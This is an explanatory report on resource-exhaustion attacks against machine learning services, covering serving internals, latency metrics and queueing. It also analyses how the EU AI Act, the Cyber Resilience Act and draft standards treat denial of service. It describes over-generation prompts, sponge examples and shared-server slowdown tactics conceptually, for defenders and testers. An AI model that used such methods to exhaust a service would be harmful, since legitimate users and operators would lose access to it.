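# Resource exhaustion and availability attacks on machine learning systems: how they work, what regulation requires, and how to test against them

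## How a machine learning service runs out of capacity

A resource exhaustion attack on a machine learning system uses up a limited resource, such as processor time, memory, energy or money, until legitimate users get no answer or get one too late to be useful. It is a form of denial of service, which has been used against websites and networks for decades. Machine learning services are unusual targets because each request takes a lot of resources to answer, and the amount varies widely between requests. The sender has a good deal of control over that amount. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that one request to a large language model can cost ten times as much as a keyword search.

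Security standards define availability as the property of being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". The wording comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard for AI systems, takes it over unchanged. Denial of service takes that property away from the people entitled to it. The glossary entry NIST's *denial of service (DoS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the blocking of authorised access and also the delaying of time-critical operations, where "time-critical" may mean milliseconds or hours depending on the service. So slowness counts. A chatbot that answers every question correctly after four minutes is, for most purposes, unavailable, and nobody can say whether a service withstands denial of service until someone has fixed how late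 is too late. (In machine learning research "availability attack" can also mean poisoning training data to ruin a model's accuracy; the subject here is loss of service.)

### Three ways to exhaust a service

The oldest method is flooding, which means sending more requests than the service can handle. Each request may be ordinary on its own.

An attacker can also send requests that each take more computation. A language model takes far longer to write a 5,000-word answer than a single sentence, and over-generation attacks exploit this by making the model produce much longer output than the task needs. Other attacks use sponge examples, which are inputs that make a model use far more energy or time than ordinary inputs of the same size. These attacks can use too few requests to trigger a limit on requests per minute.

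Users of a hosted model usually share its hardware, so one user's request can also delay others by holding memory they need or by occupying the processor in one long step. The attacker's total workload may look normal even while other users wait longer. A tester who monitors only the number of requests will miss both these delays and individual requests that use unusually large amounts of resources.

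### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes a contract of a few pages into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The server splits the text into tokens, units of about a word or part of one, and puts the request in a queue. While the user waits, the request holds a network connection but uses almost no capacity on the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the model. Which request goes next depends on the serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared two widely used engines. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, while SGLang by default gives priority to requests whose opening text it has already processed in an earlier request.

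Once admitted, the request goes through prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. The scarce resource at this stage is the GPU's arithmetic capacity, and the computation needed grows faster than the prompt's length. Doubling a prompt from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens quadruples the work in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to those before it, but only doubles the work in the other layers, so total computation rises by a factor between two and four. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) gives the factor as four because it describes the growth as quadratic, which is right only for attention. If an engine processes a long prompt in one uninterrupted step, requests that are already receiving answers get no new tokens until the step ends. Many engines now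 split long prompts into chunks to avoid this stall.

During prefill, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer. The model uses them again for each later token, so the engine stores them in GPU memory, in what is called the KV cache.

The model then writes the rest of the answer one token (a word or fragment) at a time, in a phase called decode. For every new token, the GPU must read the model's weights and the request's entire KV cache. Moving this data takes longer than calculating with it, so the limit is now memory bandwidth, the speed at which the GPU can read its own memory. Engines avoid some of this repeated reading by decoding many requests together, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. Older systems kept each batch until its longest answer was done. With continuous batching, the engine updates the batch after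 every step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones.

The KV cache grows by one token's worth at each step as the engine generates an answer, and the answer's final length can't be known in advance. A request that fits in memory when the engine admits it can therefore cause an overflow later. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) centres its analysis on this problem. When memory runs short, the engine can hold new requests in the queue. It can also interrupt a running request, either by copying its cache to the server's ordinary memory or by discarding the cache and recomputing it later. Both ways of interrupting a request use up capacity when it is scarcest.

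The request ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length, and the engine then returns the request's memory to a shared pool. Modern engines allocate memory in small blocks as an answer grows. The systems that Kwon and colleagues measured in 2023 reserved room for the longest possible answer from the start, and as little as 20.4% of their cache memory held actual tokens. An engine may keep the blocks for a common opening, such as the instructions an operator puts before every conversation, in case the next request begins the same way.

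### Measuring the delay

Two measurements describe what the user experiences. Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that:

TTFT = time of first token − time of sending

TPOT = (time of last token − time of first token) / (number of tokens − 1)

If an answer of 201 tokens begins after 0.8 seconds and finishes after 10.8, its TTFT is 0.8 seconds and its TPOT is 50 milliseconds. Time in the queue counts only toward TTFT, while competition for memory bandwidth raises TPOT. Agrawal and colleagues put reading speed at about six tokens a second, so at a TPOT above roughly 170 milliseconds, text appears more slowly than the user can read it. TPOT doesn't show pauses because it is an average. The answer in the example could have stopped for five seconds in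 the middle and still had a TPOT of 50 milliseconds.

Many services hide a model's reasoning, so the first token a reasoning model generates may come long before the first token the user sees. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore measures time to first visible token separately. A supplier who quotes a time to first token (TTFT) for a reasoning model should say whether it refers to the first generated token or the first visible one.

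An average or median over requests can also hide long delays for a minority of users. In Anwar and Keshvadi's measurements at one moderate load, vLLM and SGLang had nearly the same median TTFT, but vLLM's 95th-percentile TTFT was eight times SGLang's. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a guide to tuning language-model servers, sets its service targets on P99 TTFT and P99 TPOT, the delays that 99% of requests stay within. High percentiles need a lot of data, though. Some of Anwar and Keshvadi's runs had fewer than 200 requests, so they chose not to report P99, which would have depended on only one or two requests.

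### What happens close to full load

The simplest model of a queue has a single server and requests that arrive independently at random. If the server can complete μ requests a second and λ arrive, then over the long run

mean time in system = 1 / (μ − λ)

where the time includes both waiting and service. A server with a capacity of 10 requests a second handles a lone request in 0.1 seconds on average. Under load the same server behaves as follows.

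| Arrivals per second | Capacity in use | Mean time in system | Mean number of requests in system | P99 time in system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 s | 1 | 0.9 s |
| 9 | 90% | 1 s | 9 | 4.6 s |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 s | 99 | 46 s |

(The last column assumes service in order of arrival. Times in system then follow an exponential distribution, whose 99th percentile is about 4.6 times its mean.)

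Raising the arrival rate from 5 to 9 requests a second adds 0.8 seconds to the mean response time, and raising it from 9 to 9.9 adds another nine seconds. How much an attacker has to send therefore depends heavily on how busy the service already is, and a test run when traffic is low can make a vulnerable service look robust. An attacker can also slow the service by sending requests that take more computation, which reduces its capacity. If arrivals stay at 9 a second, reducing capacity from 10 to 9.1 requests a second also raises the mean response time to 10 seconds.

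The formula gives the shape of the curve but should not be used to predict a real server's delays. A language-model server works on many requests at once, and its capacity varies. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference with KV Cache* (2026), the service rate depends on the memory available for the cache, the scheduling method and the time each batch takes. Real traffic also tends to arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

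When arrivals match or exceed capacity the formula no longer applies, because there is no long-run average: the queue just grows. Anwar and Keshvadi caught this happening with a small deficit. They offered both engines 1.68 requests a second for ten minutes. SGLang kept pace; an older release of vLLM completed 4.4% fewer. Writing δ for that shortfall and T for the length of the run, they estimate the wait of a request that arrives halfway through as

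wait ≈ δ / (1 − δ) × T / 2

which comes to about 14 seconds. The measured median TTFT was about 12 seconds on vLLM and one second on SGLang. Across seven such runs the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.6 on average, and the workload accounts for this: it imitated AI agents that send their next request only after the previous answer arrives, so congestion slowed the arrivals too. The dependence on T is the part a tester needs. A server that falls slightly short will show half the delay in a five-minute test and twice the delay in a twenty-minute one, so a delay measured under overload means little without the length of the run beside it.

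### How much memory a request holds

In a trial run Anwar and Keshvadi pushed vLLM much further, offering 6 requests a second. It completed 1.56, the queue reached 230 requests, and the KV cache was 99.5% full. They conclude that memory, and not arithmetic, was the limit. The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

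The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are the parallel units in each layer that store keys and values, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lists 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and a two-byte number format. The product is 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB, for every token in every request in progress.

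In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran this model on a GPU with 48 GB of memory and let the engine use 90% of it, about 43 GB. The weights, 8.2 billion numbers of two bytes each, take 16.4 GB. Working memory takes some of the rest, leaving roughly 25 GB for the cache. The cache can therefore hold about 170,000 tokens, enough for ten requests of 16,000 tokens or five that fill the model's native context of 32,768.

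Ordinary requests are much smaller. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate a public trace of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in which the median prompt has 928 tokens and the median answer has 41. About 175 requests of that size would fit in the same 25 GB, so one request of 16,000 tokens takes as much memory as about sixteen typical ones. A service may also reach another limit before it runs out of memory. Wang and colleagues began with a batch size of 16. Sixteen typical requests would fill less than a tenth of the cache, so the batch would fill up before the memory unless requests were much longer.

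The cache formula should use the number of sets of keys and values, which can be smaller than the number of attention heads. Qwen3-8B has 32 attention heads that share 8 sets, so using 32 gives a cache four times too large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 2.5 MB per token for a 70-billion-parameter model by using the model's full width, which overstates the figure several times over for any model whose heads share keys and values. A load test that repeats the same prompt will overstate how many requests the service can hold when every user or attacker sends something different, because shared text is stored only once. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that a 24 GB GPU running a model comparable to Qwen3-8B has room for at most 15 separate requests of 4,096 tokens, but for 139 if nine tenths of every prompt is the same text.

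### A classifier on a device

Very little of this applies to an image classifier built into a battery-powered camera, which can run out of only energy and time. The classifier scales every picture to the same size, puts it through the same layers and returns one label. Engineers know its memory needs when they design it, no cache grows while it works, and no other users share the chip.

A device that receives 30 pictures a second from a camera has 33 milliseconds to process each one. A classifier that needs 20 milliseconds keeps up. If something increases that to 40, the device finishes only 25 pictures a second and must either skip some or fall steadily further behind. When the camera is meant to stop a machine, a late label may be as bad as none. Extra work also drains the battery, since 10 watt-hours last five hours at 2 watts but only two and a half at 4. Where the camera sets the rate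 at which pictures arrive, an attacker can hardly flood the device, and so has to make each picture take more time or energy to process, or keep waking a device designed to sleep most of the day.

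## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) does not mention denial of service in its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Whether a provider must defend against it depends on how one reads Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit and prioritising emergency calls. A chatbot that summarises contracts for office workers is normally not high-risk. The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties.

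### Article 15 paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained consistently throughout the system's life. It gives no figure for response time or uptime. Under Article 8, providers judge what is appropriate by the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider of a system that classifies emergency calls therefore has to work out how late a classification can arrive and still be useful. A tool that ranks job applications overnight can tolerate a much longer delay.

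Consistency matters when a provider plans to handle overload by switching to a smaller model. The smaller model will probably be less accurate, and paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A figure that holds only when traffic is light would mislead the buyer, so the provider should also state the smaller model's accuracy.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include response time under load. Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and foreseeable circumstances that could change them. If a provider claims that its service keeps responding under attack, a buyer should expect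 to find that claim in the instructions.

Paragraph 4 concerns robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its environment, and in particular when they come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. (The paragraph also covers feedback loops in systems that go on learning after sale, which have no bearing here.)

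Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, sets a general duty for systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through system vulnerabilities. The solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must, where appropriate, address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

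### Whether the general duty covers denial of service

The argument that the Act covers denial of service starts from the word "performance", which Article 3(18) defines as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A system that ranks emergency calls correctly but four minutes late does not achieve its purpose, so an outsider who causes the delay has altered its performance. On this view, it matters little that the list leaves out denial of service. The words "shall include" make the list open-ended, and it elaborates only on AI-specific vulnerabilities, while the general duty is not limited to them.

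Recital 76, in the Act's preamble, supports this reading. It describes cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties who try to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance or to compromise its security properties. CEN-CENELEC turned that wording into a definition in its draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. Availability is one of the three classic security properties, along with confidentiality and integrity, and *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, covers all three. The recital also mentions attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure", a category that includes flooding the servers, and expects providers to take that infrastructure into account as appropriate.

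There are three arguments against reading paragraph 5 to cover denial of service. First, the legislators listed five kinds of attack and are unlikely to have forgotten the most familiar one, which they named explicitly in the Cyber Resilience Act the same year. Second, the phrase about security properties is in a recital and not in paragraph 5, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add duties to it. Third, a recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the high-risk requirements as addressing risks inherent to AI systems and complementing other product law without duplicating it. A flood of network packets is arguably not such a risk, because it could take down a system without AI, such as a railway timetable, just as easily.

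The general duty also refers to attackers exploiting "system vulnerabilities", and it isn't obvious that finite capacity is one. Counting it as one wouldn't necessarily make compliance impossible, even though every server has a limit, because the second sentence of paragraph 5 requires only appropriate solutions. A service that lets a single account fill the whole KV cache also has a more specific weakness than finite capacity.

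Paragraph 5 also covers only "unauthorised" attackers. The better view is that this includes a paying customer who tries to disable the service with prompts that take a lot of compute, because permission to use a service does not include permission to disable it. The recital uses the word "malicious", which also describes such a customer. A provider might argue that the customer is authorised and so falls outside paragraph 5, but it can avoid the dispute by forbidding such use in its terms.

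The broad reading seems stronger, at least for the general duty. The definition of performance is part of the Act's operative text, and the narrow reading requires the word to mean less in paragraph 5 than it does in Article 3. The argument from the Act's purpose has more force on the question of how much a provider must do about an ordinary flood under this Act rather than under other security law. No court can have settled the matter, because Article 15 does not apply until December 2027. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could settle it sooner.

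### Attacks that the list may already cover

Paragraph 5 identifies data poisoning and model poisoning by what the attacker manipulates, regardless of the effect. Someone who tampers with training data so that a model writes far longer answers than it should is therefore poisoning data under the Act, even if every answer is correct.

Sponge examples fit the list less well. Paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", but a sponge example may produce the right label and take twice as long to do it. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines adversarial examples more broadly, as inputs with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Draining a camera's battery is unwanted behaviour, but even this definition would miss many over-generation prompts because they are not small changes to an ordinary input.

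The remaining candidate is "model flaws", which the Act does not define. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines a model flaw as a weakness in the design, architecture, configuration or implementation of a model that someone exploits to compromise the system's security, reliability or intended behaviour. A note lists "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" among the causes, and the draft's definition of configuration includes execution settings. A missing limit on answer length fits this description well, as does a model that a prompt can push into endless repetition.

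A flood of requests does not fit the "model flaws" category, since it would do the same damage whichever model was behind the server. Reading "model flaws" to mean any way of making an AI system fail would make the other four items on the list redundant.

### The route through robustness

Paragraph 4 avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require an attacker, so a tester can use it without proving intent. If a service stops answering when requests pile up, the provider has a robustness problem whether the requests came from a criminal, a surge of real users or a customer's faulty software repeating the same request in a loop. The paragraph's reference to interaction with "other systems" covers the faulty software almost exactly.

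One difficulty is that an overloaded server may contain no error or fault, since every component can be working as designed. Recital 75 helps because it describes robustness as resilience to undesirable behaviour that may result from limitations in the system or its environment, and limited capacity is clearly a limitation. The recital also lists "unexpected situations" as an example.

Meeting the requirements of paragraph 4 may not keep a system available. Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. A system that detects an overload, stops and hands every case to a human has failed safely, but its users have still lost the service. This may be acceptable for the camera that stops a machine, because the machine can be stopped if labels arrive late. An emergency-call centre needs its human process to handle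 calls as fast as they arrive, which requires a separate test.

Redundancy also has limits, because a sponge example that slows one server will slow a second server running the same model, even though the second server adds capacity to handle a flood of requests.

The following table matches the attacks to the readings.

| Cause of the delay | Best basis in Article 15 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
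| Flood of packets or ordinary requests | General duty in paragraph 5, with recital 76; paragraph 4 for the fallback | Not specific to AI; finite capacity may not count as a vulnerability |
| Sponge example | General duty in paragraph 5; possibly "model flaws" | The output may be correct, so "adversarial example" may not fit |
| Over-generation | "Model flaws" and the general duty | The attacker may be a paying customer |
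| Poisoned data or model that raises the cost of each request | Data or model poisoning, by name | Little, since the effect of the poisoning is irrelevant |
| Requests that slow other users on a shared server | General duty in paragraph 5 | The weakness is in the serving engine and not the model |
| Surge of real users, or faulty client software | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 requires an attacker |

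The reading of Article 15(5) matters less for a provider whose outage could injure someone, because Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever their cause. An emergency-call provider that left denial of service out of its risk analysis would have trouble defending the omission under Article 9, even if it showed that Article 15(5) does not cover such attacks.

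### The draft cybersecurity standard

Providers will often prefer to show compliance through a harmonised standard. If a system conforms to a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume under Article 40 that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. For the cybersecurity part of Article 15, the candidate is prEN 18282. It is still a draft, and its cover page warns that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard, so suppliers cannot yet validly claim compliance with "EN 18282".

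In its draft, CEN-CENELEC defines a cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and adds in a note that the loss can result from an impact on availability. An incident is any event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. Under the draft, a provider considers the system's circumstances first, then its vulnerabilities, the threats, the risks, the measures, the tests and finally the documentation. A provider that follows this order should have identified an outage as a risk before it reaches the measures.

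The headings in clauses 10 and 11 are less helpful because none of them mentions availability or denial of service. Clause 10, on measures, has headings for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws, and threats related to generative AI. Clause 11 has headings for poisoning resistance testing, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, model or algorithm exploitation testing, and composite and red-team testing, followed by a subclause on acceptance criteria.

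These headings are weak evidence, though, because they follow the list in Article 15(5) almost item for item and so would probably have the same gap. The text beneath them may still cover resource exhaustion. Anyone who has to rely on the draft should check four parts before deciding what it requires: clause 7.3, which defines the scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities; clause 8.3, which does the same for threats; clause 10.6, which covers generative models; and Annex A, which gives examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures. The German member of CEN-CENELEC sells the draft from 149.80 euros.

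The introduction is more definite about scope and excludes conventional cybersecurity for the infrastructure beneath an AI system, though that still applies. It defines "conventional" only as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI, which leaves some cases unclear. Protection against a packet flood is out of scope, while a model's tendency to write endless answers seems to be in scope. A scheduler that lets one long prompt delay everyone else's answers could be classified either way, because the draft treats the inference component, which runs the model, as part of the AI system, but shared servers of all kinds have had similar scheduling weaknesses.

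The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so even after this standard is published and cited, a provider would need other evidence that its system withstands an ordinary flooding attack. A provider may also depart from a measure that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation, so a reviewer should ask for that justification as well as the test results.

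The CEN-CENELEC draft may still change. Its catalogue entry shows that it entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), a catalogue page from Serbia's standards institute, lists a twelve-week enquiry, which would have ended on 30 July. The next stages are the closure of the enquiry and a formal vote. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date but shows no result for the enquiry, so a provider should confirm the outcome and check which edition it has before building a test plan around particular clauses.

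Two related drafts cover robustness (prEN 18229) and risk management under Article 9 (prEN 18228). CEN-CENELEC has split prEN 18229 into parts. Part 1 appears to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 accuracy and robustness, but catalogue entries for the series conflict, so a buyer should check the scope clause first. The cybersecurity draft has providers feed its findings into their overall risk process instead of setting up a separate one. With this division, an attack that overloads a service would come under one document and the backup plan that keeps users safe under another, so a test report that covers only one of them would be incomplete.

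### When the duties apply

The dates moved partly because the standards were late. Under the original Act, Article 15 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force three days later.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
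| Article 73, reporting of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| Article 15, systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Under the amended Article 111(2), a provider that put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if it significantly changes the design afterwards. This exemption doesn't cover systems intended for use by public authorities. A recital in the European Parliament and Council text extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A device manufactured in the same form for years can therefore keep the exemption, but a hosted service whose operator replaces the model every few months is unlikely to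 keep it for long.

The Omnibus moved machinery into the part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the camera that stops a machine should face requirements similar to Article 15 under those rules.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product can be high-risk. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A provider that relies on this exclusion should check whether health and safety would be endangered if the system stopped responding.

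### When an outage is a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
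- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident does not include the length of an outage or the number of users who lost service, so a tool that ranks job applicants could be down for two days without the provider having anything to report. Indirect causes do count. If an attack delays an emergency-call system by four minutes and a patient dies because the ambulance came late, the provider has a serious incident to report. If the dispatchers switched to a manual process and no ambulance was late, the attack did not cause the harm that the definition requires, and the provider has nothing to report.

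To fall in the infrastructure category, a disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, and most denial of service ends when the requests stop. An overload might qualify if it left a power grid without control long enough to destroy equipment, but a forecast that resumed after an hour would not. An outage alone would not infringe fundamental rights, but it could lead to an infringement if, for example, it caused an authority to miss a legally guaranteed deadline for a decision.

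The law firm Jones Walker summarises the reporting deadlines as fifteen days in general, ten after a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. To establish this for an outage, the provider needs records of when requests arrived and when answers left. Without them, it may know that the service was slow on a given evening but not whether a particular call waited.

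Under the amended Article 75, incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure. For medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. If an outage of an AI medical device killed a patient, the provider would therefore report the death under medical device law.

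The table's date for Article 73, 2 August 2026, is the one given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and Article 111(2) exempts systems marketed before then until they are significantly redesigned. Read together, these provisions mean that Article 73 covers almost no systems for now. A cautious provider might report a death anyway, and other laws may require it to.

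The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A provider that bases its incident procedure on the draft should check whether the Commission has replaced it.

### Providers of general-purpose models

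Many high-risk systems send requests to a large model that another company runs, so their availability depends on that company. The largest such models fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if the total computation used to train it exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The date in the table comes from Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), and the later date for older models comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Both sites reproduce the legal text.

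Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also assess and mitigate those risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The last duty is the only one that comes close to covering availability. An attack that shuts down the data centre serving a model is an attack on the model's physical infrastructure, so "adequate" protection could well include defences against it. But Recital 115 concentrates on leaks, unauthorised release, theft and ways around safety measures, which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly about who might get hold of the model.

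A long outage does not fit the Act's definition of systemic risk well, even though it would make thousands of dependent systems fail together. The definition covers risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and an outage would do as much damage with a less capable model that had as many customers.

The incident duty also has a gap, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI system, while Article 55 applies the term to models. If a model's servers go down and a hospital's triage system fails as a result, the hospital's supplier clearly has a case to examine under Article 73. The model provider, which may not know that the hospital exists, has to decide whether its own outage "indirectly" led to the harm.

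Article 55 therefore gives the provider of a high-risk system no assurance about how quickly a hosted model will answer, or whether it will answer at all. However, Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider and its suppliers, including model suppliers, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. That agreement should include the response times the supplier commits to under load and permission to test them.

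## Other laws and security standards that name denial of service

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Unlike the AI Act, it names denial of service. Annex I requires a product to protect the availability of its "essential and basic functions", including through "resilience and mitigation measures against denial-of-service attacks". This requirement also applies after an incident, so a camera that stays frozen once an attack has stopped would not meet it.

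The Act does not define denial of service, but a broad reading is easier to justify than under Article 15 of the AI Act. The duty to protect the product's functions applies whatever method an attacker uses to disrupt them. The definition of a vulnerability covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a threat can exploit, and limited capacity is at least a susceptibility. The Act therefore seems to cover both floods and inputs that take excessive computation, such as sponge examples and prompts that cause over-generation. Under a separate requirement, manufacturers must minimise the harm their products do to the availability of other people's services. That would apply to cameras that an attacker hijacks to flood a website, and probably to an AI agent that keeps resending a failed request.

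Annex I gives no figure for how much load a product must withstand. The manufacturer assesses the risks, decides which requirements apply and justifies any omissions in its technical documentation. It must test the product's security regularly and include the test reports in that documentation. Authorities can demand the documentation but customers have no general right to it, so a buyer who wants the test reports should ask for them in the contract.

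Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to the systems in Annex III of the AI Act. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For example, if attackers have found a prompt that makes a product generate output endlessly, the manufacturer may have 24 hours to report it. This duty can apply even if nobody was hurt, so its threshold is much lower than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

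### Using the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the AI Act

Some high-risk AI systems are also products under the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of that Act treats such a system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

- the product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II
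- the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

The matching provision in the AI Act is Recital 77 of its preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 77* page. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the result gives technical content to "cybersecurity", a term the AI Act left open.

For these products, the dispute over whether Article 15(5) covers denial of service matters little, because the manufacturer must address the threat under the Cyber Resilience Act anyway. The dispute still matters for hosted services, many of which fall outside that Act.

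The third condition means that complying with one law does not automatically prove compliance with the other. Under Recital 51 of the European Union text, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover outsiders' attempts to alter an AI system's use, behaviour or performance, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A manufacturer that tested its camera against packet floods but never against pictures designed to slow the classifier would struggle to justify the declaration. The condition is also somewhat circular, because the declaration has to show that the product reaches the level Article 15 requires, and Article 15 does not specify a level.

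The AI Act still governs accuracy and robustness, so a provider that relies on Article 12 needs separate evidence for its fallback under Article 15(4).

Normally the provider follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. But the Cyber Resilience Act classes some products, such as home security cameras and biometric readers, as important or critical. If such a product is a high-risk AI system that the AI Act would let the provider assess by internal control, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures may apply to the cybersecurity part of the assessment.

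### AI services that are not products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with its remote data processing. A remote server counts if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the server's software or is responsible for it.

If the developer of the chatbot that summarises contracts sells it as a phone app and runs the model on its own servers, the app is a product and the model server is part of it. If the developer offers the chatbot only through a web page, there is probably no product, because recital 12 excludes websites that do not support a product's functionality. If the app sends its requests to another company's model, that company's service is also outside the Act, because the app's manufacturer neither designed nor controls it. The manufacturer is still responsible for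 the app's own essential functions, and should arguably plan for the supplier's model failing to answer.

Even when a server is in scope, recital 11 limits the manufacturer's duty to the remote processing itself. It does not have to show under this Act that its whole company network is secure.

A developer that publishes a model as free and open-source software without making money from it is also exempt from the manufacturer's duties, because it is not supplying the model commercially. A company that builds the same model into a paid product takes on those duties for the product.

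The Act also excludes several types of products that have their own rules, including medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment. It excludes equipment developed exclusively for defence or national security too.

### Duties on operators: NIS2 and DORA

The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) regulates organisations rather than products, so it covers many of the hosted services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that NIS2 applies to cloud services, including software as a service, if the provider is at least a medium-sized enterprise. A company that sells access to a hosted language model will often fall under NIS2, but a small firm that hosts a specialist model for hospitals may be outside both laws.

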